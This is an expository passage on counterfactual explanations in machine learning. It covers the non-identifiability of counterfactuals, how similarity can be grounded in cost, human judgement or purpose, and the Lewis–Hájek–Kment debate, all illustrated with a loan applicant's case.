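For claims about the world, even unlimited experiments may not be enough. Suppose a lender offers debt counselling to a random half of its borrowers. Let X be 1 for those who get it, and let Y be 1 for those who repay. For each borrower, U is a fair coin toss that stands for everything else that affects repayment. Consider two models:

- Y = U, so counselling makes no difference to anyone.
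- Y = X xor U, which is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1, so counselling changes the outcome for everyone.

In the second model, half the borrowers repay only if they get counselling, and the other half repay only if they don't. Under either model, half of those who get counselling repay, as do half of those who don't, so a trial of any size cannot distinguish the models. If a borrower repaid without counselling, both models imply that U is 1 for that borrower. But the first model implies that the borrower would still have repaid with counselling, while the second implies that the borrower would have defaulted.

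*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) builds larger systems from these two rules. With m pairs of variables, each following one rule or the other, there are 2ᵐ possible sets of counterfactual answers. All of them agree with the results of every experiment that sets variables to fixed values. For 20 pairs, this is more than a million sets.

Most cases lie between these extremes. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) counts what the data leave unknown. There are four kinds of borrower: those who always repay, those who never do, those who repay only with counselling and those who repay only without it. Their shares add up to 1, which leaves three unknown numbers, but the trial measures only two repayment rates, so one number remains undetermined. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) describes the family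 of models that fit such data and uses the term "counterfactual influence" for the share of people whose outcome would change.

Suppose 80 per cent of borrowers repay with counselling and 50 per cent without it. The share who repay only with counselling must then be 30 percentage points higher than the share who repay only without it. The second share can be anything from 0 to 20 per cent, so the counterfactual influence, which is the sum of the two shares, is between 30 and 70 per cent. If we assume that counselling never causes anyone to default, the influence is exactly 30 per cent, but the trial can't confirm this assumption.

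A causal diagram shows which variables can affect which, and so rules out some of the models. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2023) gives the example of a casino with three slot machines. A data scientist suspects that the casino predicts which machine each customer will choose, then sets the chance of winning at 40 per cent on that machine and at 60 and 20 per cent on the other two. Over all customers, each machine pays out 40 per cent of the time, as it would if the casino predicted nothing. But under the data scientist's model, customers who chose machine 2 would have won 60 per cent of the time on machine 0.

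If we know that nothing affects both the customer's choice and the payout, we can reject that model, and the answer is 40 per cent. For the counselling trial, a causal diagram is not enough, because an arrow from counselling to repayment is compatible with a counterfactual influence of 1 per cent or 100 per cent. Xia and colleagues call a counterfactual identifiable only when all models that fit both the diagram and the available data give the same answer. In their experiments with images of digits, Lee and colleagues therefore report bounds, not single values, for attributions that depend on counterfactuals that are not identifiable.

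This problem affects advice that relies on a causal model of the applicant, but not a network's own counterfactuals, because we know the network's equations and can record any random numbers it uses. We assumed earlier that an applicant's debt is half their income plus a background term for other reasons to borrow. Suppose this term is equally likely to be positive or negative. An applicant who earns 40 and owes 30 has a background term of 10. With an income of 60, this applicant would owe 40, and Nora's lender would still reject the application with a score of −40.

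Suppose instead that the background term is added for incomes below 50 and subtracted for higher ones. The same applicant would owe only 20 with an income of 60, which gives a score of 0, enough for approval. Positive and negative terms are equally common, so both models predict the same range of debts at every income. We therefore could not tell the models apart using past applications or a trial that randomly raised people's incomes. Following the same people before and after a raise would help only if their other reasons to borrow stayed the same.

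## Settling similarity by cost, human judgement or purpose

If neither the data nor the network determines a distance, it has to come from something else. It could reflect how hard a change would be for the person concerned, how similar people judge two inputs to be, or what the explanation is for.

### What a change would cost

Barocas and colleagues suggested cost as the reference point because lenders with different training data can otherwise give the same applicant different advice. By cost they mean something like money, effort or time.

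One way to learn someone's costs is to ask them to choose between changes. Suppose Nora's costs add up, and each $1,000 of extra income costs her one unit while each $1,000 of repaid debt costs her r units. If she would rather repay $10,000 than earn $40,000 more, r is below 4. If she would rather earn $5,000 more than repay $10,000, r is above 0.5. She can get the loan by earning $20,000 more, at a cost of 20, or by repaying $10,000, at a cost of 10r, so repaying is the nearer option if r is below 2. Her two answers don't settle this, but a lender could show her both options and ask which she prefers. Estimating costs is more useful when there are hundreds of possible changes and a few dozen answers can rank them all.

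People don't always answer consistently, so a program can treat each answer as a noisy comparison:

P(prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp((c(A) − c(B)) / s))

Here c is the cost of a change and s is the amount of noise. If A costs 10 units less than B and s is 10, the person chooses A 73 per cent of the time. The program then searches for the costs that make the recorded answers most probable.

Pooling many people's answers gives more data, but the resulting costs are averages. Suppose r is 1 for Nora and 3 for another applicant with the same income and debt. Repaying debt is the nearer change for Nora, and earning more is the nearer one for the other applicant. At the average r of 2, the two changes cost the same. If the lender gives both applicants the same advice, one of them will be told to make the change that is harder for them. Barocas and colleagues think this variation between people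 undermines the idea that a lender can work out automatically what is easiest to change.

The cost of changing a feature also depends on the action a person takes, and one action can change several features. Barocas and colleagues imagine someone who could get credit with either $5,000 more income or six more months in the same job. Moving to a better-paid job raises income but resets the length of employment, so the lender may still say no. Waiting for a raise increases both, so a raise of less than $5,000 may be enough. Cost also depends on the direction of the change. Earning $20,000 more is usually harder than earning $20,000 less, but straight-line and absolute distance count the two changes as equal.

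To estimate such costs well, a lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on people's privacy to give them advice that respects their choices. Asking applicants directly avoids some of the intrusion, but they may not be able to state every constraint that matters.

### How users rate counterfactuals

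In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), Liedeker, Ell and colleagues compared seven automated measures with people's ratings. They trained classifiers to recognise poisonous mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease, and generated counterfactuals with a method that favours inputs close to typical examples of the target class. They selected 85 counterfactuals and recruited 167 people online to rate 12 each. Participants rated whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers averaged these five ratings to get an overall quality score.

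The seven measures were:

- Sparsity: the number of features changed.
- Proximity: the sum of the absolute changes.
- Closeness: the average distance to the five nearest training examples.
- Trust score: the distance to the nearest other class divided by the distance to the predicted class.
- Oracle score: the probability of the target class under the classifier, multiplied by its probability under a second, separately trained model.
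- Diversity: how unrelated the changed features are to one another.
- Completeness: how much of the SHAP attribution of the five most important features belongs to features that changed.

Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score (r = 0.307, p = 0.004), and it accounted for about 9 per cent of the variance. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1. The results differed by dataset. In the mushroom dataset, sparsity, diversity, proximity and closeness had correlations between −0.38 and −0.64 with several of the ratings. In the obesity dataset, diversity, trust score and completeness had correlations between 0.37 and 0.52. In the heart disease dataset, no correlations were significant.

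Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. However, a rating of 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and they do not mention reversing this scale. If they didn't reverse it, the preferences are the opposite of those reported, and people gave worse ratings to counterfactuals with higher trust scores. In either case, diversity was related to ratings in opposite ways in the two tasks, so a measure that works for one task may fail for another.

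Combining the measures did not help much. Liedeker and colleagues trained models on all 127 combinations, and even the best type of model did worse on average than always guessing the mean rating. One combination of three measures explained 33 per cent of the variance in satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, but this was the best result from 127 combinations tested on 25 explanations.

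With 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. All the counterfactuals came from one method, which may have limited how much their distances varied. A bigger limitation for our question is that participants never judged which of two altered inputs was closer to the original. They may have disliked an explanation for reasons unrelated to distance. Participants also agreed little with one another, which makes it harder to treat human judgement as a single standard.

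### Perceptual distances between images

With images, people can judge similarity directly, and their judgements can differ greatly from pixel distance. For example, an image of n pixels might have vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1). Moving the stripes one pixel sideways changes every value, so the straight-line distance is √n, although the two images look the same. A plain grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, is only half as far from the original.

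Perceptual distances correct for this by comparing activations in a network that has already learned to classify photographs. A common form is

d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖vₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ(x) − aₗₚ(x′))‖²

where aₗₚ is the list of activations at position p in layer l, rescaled to length one, and Nₗ is the number of positions in that layer. The weights vₗ determine how much each kind of activation counts. To set them, researchers show people an image and two distorted copies, ask which copy looks closer to the original, and fit the weights to the answers.

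People's similarity judgements are an outside source of information, but only about how things look. Two brain scans can look almost identical to most people even though one has a small tumour, so a distance fitted to these judgements could give almost no weight to the most important difference. Perceptual distance also comes from a network with flaws, and a search that minimises it may find images that are close by this measure but look different to people. Liedeker and colleagues cite a 2023 study of reconstructed images in which standard similarity measures agreed poorly with people's judgements of whether the images were recognisable.

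### Benchmarks that reward their own distance

Researchers often evaluate counterfactuals using a generic distance, which may be the same one the method minimised to produce them. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, warn that using the same flawed distance to generate and evaluate counterfactuals can give highly misleading results.

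Two searches on Nora's application show why. One minimises the total number of dollars changed, and the other minimises straight-line distance. The table gives both distances for each result, in thousands of dollars.

| What the search minimises | Income and debt it finds | Total change | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | 40, 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Straight-line distance | 44, 12 | 12 | 8.9 |

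An exact search finds the smallest possible value of the distance it minimises, so a benchmark that uses this distance favours it, whether or not the distance matters to Nora. The benchmark can still compare how well two programs search if both try to minimise the same distance. Realism scores have the same bias. A method that penalises distance from nearby training examples should do well on the closeness measure above, which averages such distances.

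Sokol and colleagues propose basing the search on uncertainty. They train several models and look for an input that the models agree on and that has a high probability of the desired class. These conditions don't depend on the original input, so on their own they would produce the same advice for every rejected applicant. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that similarity is separate from uncertainty and that some of the properties they want still require a distance.

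### The dispute over "most similar"

Philosophers also disagree about which similarities should count. The example of Nixon and the button, which Pearl used against similarity, comes from an objection Kit Fine raised against Lewis in 1975. Lewis's account seems to make it false that Nixon would have started a nuclear war by pressing the button, because a world in which the signal fails is much more like ours than a devastated one.

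Lewis replied in 1979 that everyday resemblance is the wrong standard. Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, sets out the ranking that Lewis proposed, from most to least important:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of the laws of nature.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches the actual world perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
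4. Give little or no weight to approximate matches, even in things we care about.

*Counterfactuals and Explanation* (Kment, 2006) explains how this applies to the Nixon example if the laws are deterministic. The closest worlds match ours until shortly before Nixon presses the button, when a small violation of law, such as a few extra neurons firing in his brain, leads him to press it. The missiles then launch as the laws require. A second small violation could stop the signal, but his fingerprint would still be on the button and light from the room would still be travelling into space. The later history would therefore match ours only approximately, which adds little to similarity. Removing every trace would take an enormous violation, which reduces similarity more than anything else. The worlds with a nuclear war are therefore closest, and the sentence is true.

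Hájek objects to both words in "most similar". The account ignores every world outside the top rank because of the word "most". "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" sounds false, but the account makes it true if the worlds where we are in Rome are closer. Hájek points out that the same problem arises if we rank worlds by beauty or smell.

Hájek objects to "similar" because similarity can conflict with probability. Lewis's second rule favours worlds that depart from ours as late as possible. Suppose a radioactive atom did not decay last year. Lewis's ranking implies that if it had decayed, it would have done so in the last second of the year, although that is the least probable second. Hájek would replace similarity with chance, so that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true only if the chance of C given A was 1 shortly before the time of A. This makes "if the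 cup had been released, it would have fallen" false, because an updraft might have caught it. Hájek accepts this and says such sentences are often approximately true.

Stalnaker defends similarity by allowing more than one way of selecting the closest world and treating a counterfactual as indeterminate when they give it different truth values. Lewis and Kment think that context determines which similarities matter. In an example that Kment takes from Frank Jackson, Frank is in a room on the tenth floor with no safety net outside. We would say that he would get badly hurt if he jumped. Frank replies that he would never jump without a net, so if he jumped he would be fine. Each statement can be true in its own context, because different worlds count as closest. Lewis and Kment add that a default standard applies unless the context overrides it.

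Hájek answers that if similarity is just an unspecified ranking that varies with context, the theory makes no predictions about which counterfactuals are true. This is a good objection to leaving the ranking open, but it is weaker against Kment, who proposes a definite rule. Under his rule, a fact that two worlds share makes them closer only if it has the same explanation in both.

Kment's rule helps with Nora's case. Suppose again that her debt is half her income plus a background term of zero. In a world where she earns $60,000 and still owes $20,000, her debt has a different explanation from the actual one, so the matching debt doesn't count towards similarity. The closest world is then one where she owes $30,000, and the lender still turns her down. On the form, however, the debt entry is 20 because someone typed 20, and changing the income entry doesn't change that explanation. The match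 therefore counts, and the network approves the loan.

The network gives a form the same score however we define similarity. For claims about the network, the definition therefore affects only which of the many true statements to give Nora. For claims about her life, it can also affect which statements are true.

Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that Lewis's ranking applies to social questions. It penalises violations of natural law, but does not specify what else about Nora should stay the same if she were not Latina. Pearl suggests that people can agree on similarity because they share a mental model of how the world works. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people's models depend on their social standpoint. They recommend that designers state what they mean by similarity, whether their criteria are socially justified, and whether the conclusion changes if they use a causal model instead of possible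 worlds.

### How purpose changes the alternatives

If context determines which similarities matter, an explanation's purpose should help us choose which alternatives to consider. For one black law student in the study by Wachter and colleagues, the nearest counterfactual changed the race entry and raised the test score by 5.5 points.

For recourse, a counterfactual that changes the student's race is useless because the student can't act on it. With race fixed, the estimated weights imply that the test score would have to rise by about 23 points. For an audit, the change of race is the most important part. Barocas and colleagues warn that advice about easy changes can mislead people into thinking that the decision depended on things they control. They add that an explanation meant to justify a decision may need to highlight the features that are hard or impossible to change. For debugging,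 even an input with a race entry of 0.3 is useful. No student has that value, but the network's response shows the developer that the network treats race as a quantity.

Naming the purpose of an explanation rules out some distances but does not select one. Recourse still requires costs for each change, and the lender may choose a target that suits its own interests. Barocas and colleagues describe a borrower who wants a loan only at a low interest rate. The lender could instead tell her how to qualify for a high-interest loan because it is more profitable, even though that advice may not help her get a cheaper one.

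### Reporting what holds across several distances

When several distances are reasonable, we can state them all and report only the conclusions that hold under every one. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach in logic. It compares states by which causal rules they share with the actual state and which facts differ. One state counts as closer than another only if it is at least as close in both respects and closer in at least one.

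In their example, pressing key 3 makes a video game character jump, but nobody has pressed it and the character is standing still. If the player had pressed key 3, either the rule would still hold and the character would jump, or the rule would fail and the character could stay still. The state where the character jumps preserves more rules and the state where it stays still preserves more facts, so neither is closer to the actual state. We can therefore conclude only that the character might have jumped. To conclude that it would have jumped, we have to assume that the rule stays in force.

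We can test this approach on Nora's linear score, with w = (1, 2) for income and debt repaid. As the linear formula showed, every diagonal M recommends earning more and repaying some debt, but the amounts depend on M. If we allow ratios of the first diagonal entry to the second from 1/4 to 4, the recommended increase in income falls from $10,000 to about $1,200 as the ratio rises, while the recommended repayment grows from $5,000 to about $9,400.

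If features can interact in the distance, less survives. Let M⁻¹ have ones on its diagonal and c off it, with c between −1 and 1. The nearest change is then a positive multiple of

(1 + 2c, 2 + c)

The second number is always positive, so the advice to Nora always includes repaying some debt. The first is negative when c is below −0.5, so the advice to earn more no longer holds in that range. If the diagonal entries can vary too, the advice on debt can also reverse. For example, with 9 and 1 on the diagonal of M⁻¹ and −2.5 in the off-diagonal entries, the nearest change is to earn about $26,700 more and borrow another $3,300.

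The answer also depends on the shape of the network and the type of distance. In Nora's actual network, with equal diagonal entries, the nearest approved application for any c below −0.5 has a debt of $10,000 and an unchanged income, so she never has to earn less. Under a weighted absolute distance, the nearest approved application usually differs from hers in only one feature. If we allow these distances as well as the diagonal matrices, we can no longer say that she should change both features, but we can still say that she never needs to earn less or borrow more.

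The same check works for attributions. Across the three methods and two baselines used earlier, the score for Nora's income ranged from −10 to 40, while the score for her debt ranged from −30 to −20. We can report that her debt counted against her, but we can't say whether her income helped or hurt. Even the conclusion about debt depends on which baselines we include. It would reverse if we compared her with someone who had the same income and a debt of $30,000.

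For activation patching, we can vary the source run. Copying surplus raised Nora's score more than copying burden did with both of the source applicants used earlier, so we can report that difference. We can't report that surplus is sufficient for approval, because it was sufficient with only one of those applicants.

The lender should state the set of distances before seeing the results, because otherwise it could remove any distance that gives an inconvenient one. But if the set is too wide, almost no conclusion will hold under every distance in it. The applicant's own answers can narrow the set. Nora's first two answers put r between 0.5 and 4. Either option could be the nearest in that range, so the lender should tell her about both. If she then says she would rather repay $10,000 than earn $20,000 more, r is below 2, and repaying debt is the nearer option for every remaining value.
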